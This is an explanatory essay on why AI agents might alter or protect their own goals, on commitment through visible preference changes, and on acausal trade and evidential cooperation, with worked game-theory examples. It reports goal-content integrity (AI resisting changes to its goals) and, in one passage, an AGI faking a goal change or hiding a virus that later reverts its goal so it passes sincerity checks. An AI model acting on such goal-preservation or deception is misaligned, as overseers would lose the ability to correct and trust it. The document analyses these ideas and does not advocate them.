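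In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on how advanced AI systems would behave, Omohundro (2009) expected such systems to protect their utility functions. If a malicious arsonist talked a book-loving agent into wanting to burn books, the agent would go on to destroy what it now values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this motive goal-content integrity and thought it in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can duplicate itself may have little reason to protect any single copy, but it has a strong reason to make sure that the remaining copies pursue the same goal.

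### Omohundro's exception

Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions, such as an agent that deletes part of its utility function to save storage space. He credited another to Carl Shulman, in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would greatly harm the agent itself, and then reveals this desire to potential attackers. If they believe that it would retaliate however much it stood to lose, they may leave it alone.

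Bostrom applied the same idea to promises. An agent might miss out on good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side. It could start to value keeping its commitments for their own sake and let others verify the change. Bostrom suggested that agents able to change their goals flexibly and openly could use this ability to enforce deals among themselves.

The fullest treatment is by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AGI would want to change its utility function:

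1. It expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Miller and colleagues argue that the best behaviour by an agent's old goal sometimes includes changing that goal, because others respond to the goal itself. This answers an objection to the first condition, which can look contradictory because an agent could apparently keep its old goal and still behave in the way that scores better by it. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner will shoot you, and destroy everything you value, unless you change what you want. Pretending won't work because the villain can see the difference.

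The usefulness of changing one's goals depends on which decision theory an agent follows. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent that follows causal decision theory could get the lift by acquiring a strong desire to keep its promises, if the driver could detect that desire. An updateless agent would pay without any new desire. Changing goals is therefore most useful to agents that have no other way to commit themselves, or that can show others a goal more easily than a decision procedure.

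An agent can sometimes win trust with only a small change to its goals. Miller and colleagues describe Alice, who would treat an AGI well if she could trust it to reward her afterwards. Suppose the two play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, but Alice moves first and the AGI sees her move. If she cooperates, the AGI gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so it defects. Alice expects this and defects too, and they get 2 each. Now suppose the AGI promises to cooperate if she does, and visibly adds to its goals a penalty of slightly more than 2 for breaking the promise, though it still doesn't care about Alice. She can then safely cooperate, and the AGI gets 3 instead of 2 by its original standards.

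Reputation could provide some of the needed trust, but it may be worth less to an agent that can rewrite its goals. If the agent cheats one partner in public, it can win back the trust of later partners by modifying itself. They know this, so they rely less on its fear of losing its reputation. An agent that could make itself honest but chooses not to also looks suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare this to a truth-telling spell that people could cast on themselves before a first date or a criminal trial. Once such a spell existed, people would have less trust than before in anyone who refused to cast it.

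Complete honesty can also put an agent at a disadvantage. In another of their examples, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. An AGI that cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If losing the castle means a loss of 10 and a raid means a loss of 3, the honest AGI loses 5 on average. An AGI known to be a liar loses only 3, because the attacker learns nothing from what it says.

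### How much sharing is enough

An agent could instead start to care directly about the other agent. For example, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma could maximise its own payoff plus w times the other player's.

| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Other player cooperates** | 3 + 3w | 5 |
| **Other player defects** | 5w | 2 + 2w |

Cooperation is at least as good in both rows when w is 2/3, and strictly better when w is higher. A full merger with equal weights corresponds to w = 1, so two agents can cooperate while staying well short of a common goal. At w = 2/3, each still values a gain for itself one and a half times as much as an equal gain for the other.

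This number is closely related to a game's "selfishness level", a measure that Apt and Schäfer (2011) introduced in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. They add α times the total payoff of all the players to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total becomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by switching alone. Here it equals a player's gain from defecting from mutual cooperation, divided by the resulting fall in the total. The player gains 2 and the total falls from 6 to 5, so the level is 2. A player with α = 2 counts its own payoff three times (once as its own and twice as part of the total) and the other's payoff twice, which gives the ratio of 2/3 again.

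Like the weights in a merger, the threshold depends on how the agents scale their utilities. Apt and Schäfer also require only that some equilibrium be optimal, so bad equilibria can remain. If mutual defection paid 2.5 each instead of 2, the selfishness level would still be 2, but a player facing a defector would want to cooperate only if w were at least 1. With w = 0.8, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be equilibria, so the players would keep cooperating if they started there but could also get stuck in mutual defection.

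In large groups, agents can cooperate even if they give each other's payoffs very little weight. In Forethought's example, each of a million galaxy owners gains 0.999 by keeping a galaxy for private simulations, which reduces the group's total payoff by 999. The selfishness level is the ratio of these numbers, 0.001. If each owner gave every other owner's payoff about a thousandth of the weight of their own, they would all contribute to the shared good without a contract.

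But nobody gains by being the only one to change. An owner who starts to care about the others loses 0.999 by their old standards and gets nothing in return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player with w above 2/3 cooperates even when a selfish opponent exploits it, so it gets 0 where it used to get 2. The AGI that promised to return Alice's cooperation avoids this risk because its new motive applies only if she cooperates. To be worth adopting, concern for another agent usually has to be conditional too, for example on the other agent having made the same change.

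### Hired agents and evolved preferences

Economists have studied similar choices for decades. A company owner can't change their own preferences, but they can hire a manager and pay them to pursue something other than profit. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their total output. If both maximise profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one owner publicly offers its manager a bonus of 3 per unit sold, and lowers the manager's salary to pay for it. The manager makes 6 units, and the rival's best response is to cut back to 3. Rewarding the manager for sales as well as profit therefore raises the owner's profit from 16 to 18, while the rival's falls to 9.

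The rival can do the same. If each owner chooses the best bonus for themselves given the other's, both offer 2.4 per unit, each firm makes 4.8 units, and each owner earns only 11.52. Each change of preferences served the owner who made it, but both owners earn less than if neither could hire a manager.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, proved that this need not happen. If the contracts between players and their representatives are common knowledge, any Pareto optimal outcome of the original game can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing only their own plan at any stage. With suitable contracts, the two firms could each make 3 units and earn 18, at their customers' expense. A simple bonus or penalty per unit would not achieve this, because each owner would gain by changing it. Like the theorem on program equilibria,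 the result shows how much cooperation is possible but does not determine which of many outcomes the players will reach.

Preferences can also work as commitments even if nobody chose them. In the indirect evolutionary approach in economics, agents maximise their subjective preferences, but material payoffs determine how many descendants they have. Evolution can then favour agents that care about each other's success. In a population of selfish players who always defect, everyone gets a payoff of 2. Then a few newcomers arrive who would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one, and who can recognise each other. They defect against the original population and get 2, but cooperate with each other and get 3, so they spread.

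DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, point out that the usual models artificially restrict the strategies agents can use. In these models, newcomers who care about others succeed because they cooperate with the right partners. A selfish agent that could follow any strategy might do the same without caring about anyone. We could therefore infer little about agents that can choose their strategies freely from evidence that evolution has produced concern for others in simple creatures.

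### When others can only partly see the change

The newcomers could not spread if everyone's preferences were hidden, because a newcomer would have to treat all its partners alike, and almost all of them would be defectors. Economists have generally found that evolution favours self-interest when agents meet at random and know nothing about each other's preferences. Likewise, in many models, hiring a manager loses most of its strategic benefit if rivals can't see the manager's contract.

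Between these extremes, the reliability of the information matters more than its frequency. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that outcomes like mutual defection can become unstable even if agents rarely observe each other's preferences, as long as the observation is fully revealing. If two players see each other's preferences clearly in one meeting out of a hundred, newcomers can cooperate in just those meetings and defect in the other ninety-nine, where they lose nothing. They therefore still spread, although slowly.

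*A note on evolution of preferences* replies that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, no matter how often the signal arrives. (In a strict equilibrium, such as mutual defection, anyone who switches alone does worse.) Even a fairly good signal may not be enough while newcomers are rare. Suppose newcomers make up 1% of the population and a signal, available in every meeting, identifies a partner correctly 90% of the time. In 1,000 meetings, a newcomer meets 10 fellow newcomers and 990 defectors. The signal marks 9 of the newcomers as friendly, but also 99 of the defectors. A newcomer that trusted the signal would gain at most 1 in each of 9 meetings and lose 2 in each of 99.

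An agent can use the same calculation to decide whether to trust another agent that says it has changed its goals. Suppose the other agent has really changed with probability q and will defect if it hasn't. Cooperating with it yields 3q on average, while refusing to deal leaves both sides with 2, so the agent should cooperate only if q is above 2/3, which matches the earlier threshold by coincidence. Now suppose a test passes every honest agent and catches 90% of the liars. If half of those who say they have changed are lying, passing the test raises q to about 91%, and the agent should cooperate. If nine in ten are lying, passing raises q only to about 53%, and the agent should refuse.

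Miller and colleagues suggest several ways for agents to learn each other's goals. Agents could read each other's code, or submit it to a program that reveals only their utility functions. An agent's behaviour also reveals something about its goals, as a human's does. An agent that wanted to reveal nothing about its goals would have to act at random and would achieve very little.

But an agent serves its original goal even better if it convinces others that it has changed when it hasn't. Others know this and will look for evidence that is hard to fake, so Miller and colleagues expect many AGIs to choose utility functions that are easy to verify. They also describe a subtler way to cheat, in which the agent really changes its goal but first hides a virus near its code that will later change the goal back. The agent would pass any test of its sincerity, because after the change it does not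 want to revert. It might even spend resources searching its own code for such a virus, since it can't be sure that its former self didn't plant one and erase the memory. All this checking adds to the resources spent on enforcement.

### A paperclip maximiser that comes to hate paperclips

An agent can make a series of changes to its goals that each look good at the time but lead to disaster by the standard of its original goals. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both adopt a utility function that weights the two products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

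For example, each of the original AIs might expect to make 40 units of its product alone and 60 if they work together. War with the newcomer would leave 20 of each product, while joining it would produce 150 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared utility function, war is worth 20 and joining is worth 75, so they join it. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, even though each of the two changes it agreed to was an improvement by the goal it had at the time.

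Miller and colleagues propose that the paperclip maximiser, when it makes the first change, also give itself an enormous dislike of any later change that would be a loss under its original goal. It would then refuse to join the newcomer, because 20 paperclips are better than none. If the newcomer knows about this safeguard before it makes its threat, it has a reason to offer better terms, such as 25 paperclips and 120 thumbtacks, which all three AIs would prefer to war.

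If the newcomer refuses to compromise, the safeguard causes a war, and the thumbtack maximiser gets 20 thumbtacks instead of 150 because its partner was cautious. It might demand a larger weight at the start to compensate for this risk. Miller and colleagues identify another drawback to winning trust. The original paperclip maximiser would like its future self to stay free to make changes that would produce more paperclips, but its partner has little reason to trust a fondness for thumbtacks that the next change could easily erase. The partner would want any later change to satisfy both the shared goal and the original one.

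The safeguard also doesn't protect against a sufficiently terrible threat. If war would destroy every paperclip, joining an AI that agreed to spare one would be better even by the original goal. An agent could also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, but then it would need to define blackmail. Miller and colleagues note how hard it is to distinguish a negotiator who insists on $80 out of $100 from a barista who refuses to sell a latte for less than $3.95. cousin_it had run into the same difficulty with extortion.

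### Two negotiators who each demand $80

In one bargaining game, two negotiators have to agree on how to split $100 and get nothing if they fail. If one visibly gives itself an overwhelming aversion to accepting less than $80, the other's best response is to take $20. If both do this, no split satisfies both, and they get nothing.

Suppose the two agents would split the money equally if neither changed its goals, and each has to decide whether to change before it can see what the other has done. An agent that expects the other to change with probability x gets an average of 80(1 − x) dollars by changing and 20x + 50(1 − x) dollars by not changing. Changing is better whenever x is below 60%. If both change with exactly that probability, neither has a reason to do anything else. They then deadlock 36% of the time and average $32 each, compared with the $50 each would get if neither were able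 to change.

This is a commitment race, but changing one's goals may make it harder to undo. Two agents that had merely announced their demands would both be glad to withdraw them after a deadlock, but these two now find it repugnant to accept $50 or to become agents that would. The rule that protected paperclips would not help, because it requires a change to be acceptable under the current goal as well as the original one. The agents would have done better to adopt a conditional aversion from the start, such as one that applies only if the other side hasn't made the same change, though this again requires them to see each other's goals clearly enough to tell.

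### Competition and the orthogonality thesis

How far an agent will go in changing its goals depends on how much it needs others. Miller and colleagues distinguish three environments. An AGI that is by far the most powerful agent has no reason to change its goals, since it doesn't matter how others treat it. An AGI with a few strong rivals will probably change its utility function somewhat. In extreme competition, where falling slightly behind means death, an AGI may give up almost everything it originally valued.

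They present this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. They distinguish two versions. The strong version is that almost any intelligence and almost any goal are compatible in any given environment. The weak version is that almost any such pair is compatible in at least some environment. A smarter AGI probably understands game theory better and so will choose different changes to its goals, which makes those goals depend partly on its intelligence. If so, the strong version is false, but the weak one still holds, because a dominant AGI can have any goal.

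Miller and colleagues' argument is compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle. Bostrom also listed agents that change their goals to impress others as an exception to goal-content integrity. Miller and colleagues stress that their analysis does not weaken the case that AGI is dangerous. An AGI that became dominant before it needed anyone's trust would keep whatever goal it started with.

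Their boldest prediction is about extreme competition, which they define by four conditions:

- Many AGIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An AGI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
- They all have the same technology.
- They do not coordinate to reduce the competition.

Suppose that each day, every AGI meets another at random in a game resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma. They can reliably cooperate only by showing, through their utility functions, that they will cooperate with partners who show the same. Let p be the share of its utility function that an AGI devotes to influencing others in this way. An AGI with a higher p wins more resources. If most AGIs are struggling to survive, any AGI with a slightly lower p than its rivals will die, so p rises toward 1. The survivors may end up with nearly identical utility functions.

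Miller or one of his two coauthors (the paper doesn't say which) teaches the logic with a story. Lord Voldemort destroys a starving city's food, then offers to free 70% of its people from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves the most. Competition pushes nearly everyone either to accept death or to mutilate themselves almost to the point of death. A binding agreement to limit the mutilation would spare the survivors most of the harm, and an agreement to cap p would likewise let AGIs keep much of their original goals. But each AGI would be tempted to cheat, perhaps by changing its goals in a way that only one useful neighbour could see.

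The paper supports these claims with stories and simple games rather than data, and it calls convergence "merely a possibility". The fourth condition is the least secure, because the point of changing one's goals is to make deals easier, and agents that can make deals could agree to compete less. Miller and colleagues accept that convergence would undermine itself to the extent that it helped the AGIs cooperate.

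There may also be no single best utility function to converge on. Suppose that AGIs can be aggressive or passive when they dispute a prize of $100. An aggressive AGI takes the whole prize from a passive one, and two passive ones share it equally. Two aggressive ones fight, which costs each of them $100 for an even chance of winning the prize, so each loses $50 on average. An aggressive AGI then earns more than a passive one when fewer than half of the others are aggressive, and less when more than half are, so the population settles at half of each.

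AGIs might still fight even if their values converged completely. If they all came to care a little about paperclips, they would share that goal, but extreme competition mainly rewards concern for one's own survival and resources. Two survivors could have identically worded utility functions and still fight over everything, like Skalse's two copies.

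## Acausal trade: cooperation without contact

An agent that changes its goals can win trust only if others can see the change, but acausal traders can't observe each other. They may be too far apart for any signal to pass between them, or in separate universes, so neither will find out whether the other kept its side of the deal. They also can't fight, so without a deal they lose only the gain from trade. That gain replaces the conflict cost in Skalse's inequality.

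Agents can gain from acausal trade only if they care about things they will never observe. *Acausal trade barriers*, a forum post, imagines two agents with no causal connection. Clippy's utility rises by 1 with every extra paperclip, and Stapley's rises by 1 with every extra staple. Stapley can benefit Clippy by making paperclips, but only if Clippy values paperclips wherever they are, not just in its own warehouse.

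### Mutual modelling and superrationality

Two different mechanisms share the name "acausal trade". In mutual modelling, each agent predicts how the other decides, and helps only if the prediction shows that the other would return the favour. For Clippy, this takes four steps:

1. Clippy uses what it knows about physics, evolution and the design of minds to estimate which agents exist elsewhere and what they want.
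2. It picks out a likely partner, Stapley, and models how Stapley makes decisions.
3. It checks whether Stapley would make paperclips on predicting that Clippy will make staples, and would refuse otherwise.
4. If so, Clippy makes staples. Stapley has gone through the same steps and makes paperclips.

Clippy can't gain by planning to cheat, because if Stapley's model of Clippy is accurate, it will include the plan, and Stapley will make no paperclips. FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, follows a similar rule, but it can read its opponent's code, while Clippy has to work out from general knowledge what Stapley's code might be.

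Superrationality means cooperating because a similar reasoner facing the same problem will probably choose as you do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced the term in 1983. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts Hofstadter's thought experiment. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer "C" or "D" without communicating. Each C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. The letter tells them that they all reason similarly about such problems.

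Whatever the others do, a participant earns $5 more by answering D (defect) than C (cooperate). But each participant gets $38 if everybody answers C and only $5 if everybody answers D. A superrational participant argues that the others will probably reason the same way and reach the same answer. So the realistic outcomes are that nearly everyone cooperates or nearly everyone defects, and the first is much better.

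Hofstadter denied that this involves telepathy or strange forms of causation. He compared it to children dividing 507 by 13. They all get 39 without influencing one another, because they are working out an answer rather than picking one.

A superrational agent can have reason to help someone who can't repay it. In another of Oesterheld's examples, the participants stand in a long line, and each can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next person. Nobody can reward the person behind them. But a participant who doesn't know its place in the line probably has someone behind it who faces the same choice, so its generosity is evidence that it will receive $5. If the participants know their places, this argument may fail. The first participant has nobody behind it and keeps the $2, so the second expects nothing and keeps the $2 too, and so on down the line.

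Acausal trade could matter when power is unequal, because ordinary bargaining then gives the weak very little. A civilisation that discovers a much weaker one could take its resources at no risk. But if it doesn't know whether a stronger civilisation will one day discover it, sparing the weaker one is evidence that the stronger one will spare it too. A civilisation that knows it is the strongest doesn't have this reason to spare the weak, unless it is updateless.

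Mutual modelling requires an agent to know a lot about how the other decides, whereas superrationality can fail if an agent learns what the others have chosen. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the participants' postcards and reliably tells each of them that almost all the others will defect. Each participant then learns nothing new about the others from its own choice, so it defects. Everyone hears much the same prediction, so it comes true. They would all have done better if they had committed to cooperating before hearing it.

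### How strong the connection has to be

Lewis's formula implied that, with the usual payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an evidential reasoner cooperates if it thinks the probability that the other player will match its choice is above 5/6. At 90%, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for cooperating and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 for defecting. At 80%, it is 2.4 for cooperating and 2.6 for defecting.

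In a trade between different values, Clippy might give up 4 paperclips to make 8 staples, while Stapley can give up 4 staples to make 8 paperclips. Let g be the probability that Stapley gives if Clippy gives, and h the probability that Stapley gives if Clippy doesn't. Giving is worth 8g − 4 to Clippy, and not giving is worth 8h. So Clippy should give only if

g − h > 1/2.

Clippy should give only if Stapley is sufficiently more likely to give when Clippy gives than when it doesn't. If Stapley gives with probability 0.9 when Clippy gives and 0.6 when it doesn't, Clippy expects a payoff of 3.2 from giving and 4.8 from keeping its paperclips, so it should keep them. If the second probability is 0.3, the expected payoff from keeping them falls to 2.4, and Clippy should give.

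A gift is worth giving if it raises the probability of a return gift by more than what the giver loses divided by the value of the return gift. If one gift benefits many partners at once, a much weaker connection is enough. In Hofstadter's game, a participant who cooperates gives up $5. If this raises the chance that each of the other 19 cooperates by d, the participant gains 38d dollars on average, so d has to be only a little over 13%.

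When mutual modelling works, g − h is close to 1, because Stapley gives only if it predicts that Clippy will. In superrationality, g − h depends on how similar the agents already are.

### What takes the place of enforcement

Acausal traders cannot monitor or punish each other, so they have to rely on prediction or correlation, which also have drawbacks.

Modelling a distant civilisation in enough detail to show how it makes decisions might take a great deal of computation. An agent also can't be sure that its partner exists. Stuart Armstrong's introductory LessWrong post on acausal trade describes agents in separate rooms who each exist only with some probability. They can act only in their own rooms and may not know one another's utility functions. If Clippy thinks there is an 80% chance that Stapley exists, its gift has to raise the chance that an existing Stapley gives by more than 0.625,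 compared with 0.5 if Stapley were certain to exist. If the chance that Stapley exists is 50% or less, Clippy can't gain from the trade even with perfect correlation.

Some gifts will also go unreturned. Suppose that Stapley gives with probability 0.75 if Clippy gives, and never otherwise. Clippy gains 2 on average, half of what it would gain from a certain exchange, and one time in four it gives up 4 paperclips and gets nothing back. It never learns whether Stapley gave. A trader who dealt with the same partner repeatedly would notice a cheat after one round, but an acausal trader with a mistaken model of its partner could go on making useless gifts forever.

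How easily agents can trade also depends on what they want. In a later post on LessWrong, Armstrong suggests that trade is easiest when the agents' goals hardly compete. For example, if one agent wants staples and another wants green objects, both can make green staples. Simple or common goals also help, because distant agents are more likely to guess them. An agent that cares about the average quality of something across the universe is a poor partner, since extra copies may lower the average. Distant agents can't serve some goals, such as a network in which every member knows every other member's name, because nobody outside can add to it.

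### Cooperation across a very large universe

Superrationality rarely applies on Earth, as Oesterheld accepts, because people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. But if the universe beyond what we can observe is large enough, it probably contains many agents that reason much as humans do, including about this problem, and we will never have direct evidence of what they choose.

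Oesterheld illustrates the possible gains with n agents whose choices match perfectly. Each can produce b units of value for itself, or c units for each of k other agents chosen at random. If they all give, each agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from each gift. It therefore expects n × (k/n) × c, or kc in total, and should give if kc is greater than b. With one recipient per gift, an agent should help a stranger whenever it can do more for the stranger than for itself, giving its own values no priority.

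For less symmetrical cases, Oesterheld argues that the best compromise is for all cooperating agents to maximise a single weighted sum of their utility functions, with impartial weights. If agents favour their own values, they miss some of the gains. Suppose Clippy and Stapley can each make 10 of their own product or 15 of the other's, and each gives its own product twice the weight. Clippy values 10 paperclips at 20 and 15 staples at 15, so it makes paperclips. Stapley makes staples for the same reason, and each gets 10 of what it wants. With equal weights, each would make the other's product, and both would get 15.

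This resembles a merger, except that the agents never meet and each has to work out the shared utility function alone. Oesterheld had no formal proof that everyone should use the same sum. He also left open how to set the weights, though he suggested choosing them so that everyone expects the same gain from the compromise. He noted that agents can get some of the benefit without a precise formula, for example by not harming another value system when their own would gain only a little.

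### Treutlein's model

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023, first written in 2018) presents a formal model in which many agents live in separate universes. Each agent knows its own type, which consists of its values and circumstances, and uses it to estimate how common other types are. Agents of the same type act alike, and what an agent gets from one universe doesn't depend on what happens in another.

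If there are n agents, one of type t expects a utility of

u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(s | t) × u(s, t).

Here u(s, t) is what an agent of type s produces for one of type t, and p(s | t) is the probability a type-t agent assigns to any other agent being of type s. The sum runs over all types, including t. When n is very large, the first term hardly matters, so almost everything an agent values depends on what others do elsewhere.

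An agent considering a compromise therefore has to weigh the help it would gain from other types against some of the effort that agents of its own type elsewhere would stop putting into its goal. In the trade of 4 units for 8, suppose Clippy thinks a share p of all agents want paperclips and the rest want staples. If everyone trades, Clippy gains 8(1 − p) per agent and loses 4p, so it should join only if p is below 2/3. An agent that expects almost everyone to share its values has little to gain from a compromise.

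The agents can gain from trade even if one has more resources than the other. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice gets 1 unit of utility from each unit of resources anyone spends on her goal. Bob gets the square root of twice the amount spent on his goal in each place, so the first unit spent in a place is worth much more to him than the fifth. If each serves only their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. Under Nash's bargaining rule, which maximises the product of their gains, Alice spends 1.85 of her units on Bob's goal, and Bob spends 3.15 of his on hers. Alice then gets 11.3 and Bob about 3.8.

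Separate agents, like a single successor, reach a Pareto optimal outcome if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with positive weights. Treutlein proves that the outcome is not Pareto optimal if they maximise different sums and their options vary smoothly. This supports Oesterheld's view that everyone should use the same sum, though the theorem does not require the weights to be impartial.

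One way to choose weights is to rescale the utility functions so that they all have the same variance, which Oesterheld had thought promising. Treutlein objects that this can leave an agent worse off than if it hadn't cooperated. In a two-player example, one player loses 1 and the other gains 3 compared with each pursuing its own goal, so the first player would refuse. Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome by Nash's rule and derive the weights from it. Since the agents can't discuss which rule to use, they need one that similar agents are likely to find independently, and a simple rule based on plausible principles is a good candidate.

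The model describes what superrational agents might do using the dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Roughly, this is a set of beliefs about how the agents' choices are correlated, under which each agent expects to do best when it treats its own choice as evidence about the others' choices. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a dependency equilibrium, because an agent can consistently believe that the other will cooperate if it does and defect if it doesn't. More generally, any outcome at least as good for everyone as an ordinary Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Like the corresponding theorem about program equilibria, this result allows so many outcomes that the agents can't use it to work out which one to expect. If the agents' choices are independent, the only equilibria left are those in which each agent pursues only its own goal.

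Another problem with large groups is that some members may do better by leaving. In one example, three agents get 3 each without cooperation. Nash's rule gives the first two about 4.3 each and the third about 5.7, although the third can do very little for the others. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. Treutlein proves that, under certain assumptions about how outsiders respond, there is always a compromise that no group would want to leave. But that compromise may leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In another example, two agents get 5 each by pursuing their own goals, which incidentally gives a third agent 15. If the first two compromise with each other, they get 8 each and the third drops to 5.

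It is therefore unclear what the agents should treat as the outcome without a deal, which Nash's rule requires them to know. They might even base a deal on threats they could have made. Treutlein doubts that threats matter much between agents that never communicate, but shows that a compromise based on threats can also be a dependency equilibrium, even if it is worse for one agent than no cooperation.

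The model also assumes a common prior, meaning that agents with the same information would agree on all probabilities. It covers only finitely many agents, though a universe large enough for this kind of cooperation may well be infinite. The most important gap is that the model takes the correlations between agents as given. Treutlein leaves open how a human could judge them, or whether anyone can rigorously justify the belief that choosing Nash's rule makes others likely to choose it too.

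### Universes that specialise

More recently, some proponents have suggested that the largest gains may come from differences between universes. Some universes may have physical laws that make them far better than ours at producing what we value, while ours may be unusually good at producing something that agents elsewhere want. An advanced civilisation could simulate many possible universes, find out what the cooperating agents in them value, and fill its own galaxies with whatever it can make most efficiently by the shared standard. If every civilisation did this, each universe would mostly contain things its own inhabitants did not particularly want.

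Suppose that each star in Clippy's universe can yield 1 paperclip or 100 staples, and each star in Stapley's can yield 100 paperclips or 1 staple. With 1,000 stars each, Clippy can make 1,000 paperclips alone and Stapley can make 1,000 staples. If each makes the other's product instead, Clippy gets 100,000 paperclips and Stapley gets 100,000 staples. Clippy now gives up 1 paperclip for every 100 that Stapley might make in return, so its gift has to raise the chance of a return gift by only one percentage point, instead of 50. Large differences between universes could therefore make up for weak correlation.

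Acausal trade differs from ordinary trade in goods because nothing can move between the universes. An agent that cares only about its surroundings gains nothing when something it wants is made in a place it can never reach. Clippy benefits only because it values paperclips wherever they are. If all civilisations came to want the same things, they would have no reason to trade, though each might still have to choose what to make. The proposal assumes that acausal cooperation works, so it addresses how much agents could gain from trade, not whether they can trade.

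### Whether evidence is a reason to act

Causal decision theorists reject both mechanisms for the same reason that they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Clippy's gift can't change what Stapley does, so in their view Clippy just loses 4 paperclips by giving it, whatever the gift reveals about Stapley. Oesterheld cites a survey published in 2014 in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

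Even causal agents have reason to bind themselves to cooperate in some future dilemmas. But Oesterheld points out that this reason doesn't extend to cooperating with agents elsewhere in the universe, because a causal agent can no longer influence whatever makes those agents similar to it.

Another reply is a wager. Treutlein notes that an agent unsure which decision theory is right may have reason to cooperate even if it thinks evidential theory unlikely. Suppose that Clippy gives causal theory a 90% chance of being right. If causal theory is right, Clippy loses 4 paperclips by giving. If evidential theory is right, giving may be evidence of a net gain of millions of paperclips across the universe, and a 10% chance of that outweighs the loss. Someone who gives evidential theory no credence, or who thinks it's wrong to average the verdicts of rival theories, won't accept the wager.

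### Correlation between agents with different goals

An agent's choice is good evidence about what its exact copies will choose, but copies with the same impartial goal have no need to trade. Agents with different goals could gain much more from trade, but they may also reason differently. If the correlation between agents' choices disappears as their values diverge, superrationality works only between agents with little to gain from trade.

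Oesterheld doubts that correlation is so limited. An evidential reasoner can want almost anything, so agents with very different goals may still share a way of making decisions. The correlation also doesn't have to be strong if there are enough agents. Even if the choices of 99.99% of them were uncorrelated with ours, there might be a billion others, each one percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do. Our cooperation would then be evidence of 10 million additional cooperators.

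Large numbers don't fully answer the objection, because they multiply the losses as well as the gains. Clippy's giving is also evidence that other paperclip maximisers are giving up paperclips. Suppose that Clippy's choice raises the chance that each of them gives by x, and the chance that each staple maximiser gives by y, and that the two kinds are equally common. In a very large universe, Clippy gains in proportion to 8y and loses in proportion to 4x, so it should give only if y is more than half of x, however small both are. Treutlein's model allows for this by letting an agent give less weight to types with other values if it doubts that they share its way of deciding.

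### Simulations of simulations

If Clippy and Stapley each decide by simulating the other, they face the same endless regress as two programs that run each other. They could escape it the way such programs do, by looking for proofs or by occasionally cooperating without running a simulation, but because they are distant, they would have to work from their own reconstructions of each other. Each would also have to guess which method the other uses, since a method that finishes against one kind of program may run forever against another.

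Superrationality appears to avoid the regress when agents and their situations are alike, because a participant in Hofstadter's game only has to notice that the others are like itself. The regress can return when the agents or their situations differ. Treutlein sees no principled distinction between the two mechanisms. To learn what its choice implies about a similar but not identical agent, Clippy has to work out what that agent would conclude, while that agent is trying to work out the same about Clippy. Clippy can't settle its beliefs before choosing, because what it should believe may depend on how it has committed to respond. Such agents could therefore face a commitment race even though they never meet.

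### Small networks and unusual agents

Armstrong argued that a small trading network can lose more than its missing members would have contributed, because the remaining members gain less from trading and so have less reason to contribute. He called this the "double decrease".

For example, suppose each agent can produce something worth x to every other member of its network, but loses x²/2 by doing so. If each has 10 partners, the best common policy is to set x at 10. Every agent then receives 100 and loses 50, for a net gain of 50. With 5 partners, the best x is 5, and every agent receives 25 and loses 12.5, for a net gain of 12.5. Halving the number of partners also halves what each partner gives, so the net gain falls to a quarter.

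Treutlein found a similar effect when agents doubt that others have different goals from their own. Its size depends on how quickly returns diminish. His formulas give the following gains, as a percentage of what an agent would get without trade.

| Chance that another agent has the other goal | Utility is the square root of resources | Utility is the logarithm of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
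| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

The last column is for a billion units of resources, and its exact percentages depend on the size of a unit. With logarithmic utility, an agent with huge resources loses little by giving up some of them, and its partner gains a lot from the first small share. Trade can then remain worthwhile even if suitable partners are fairly rare.

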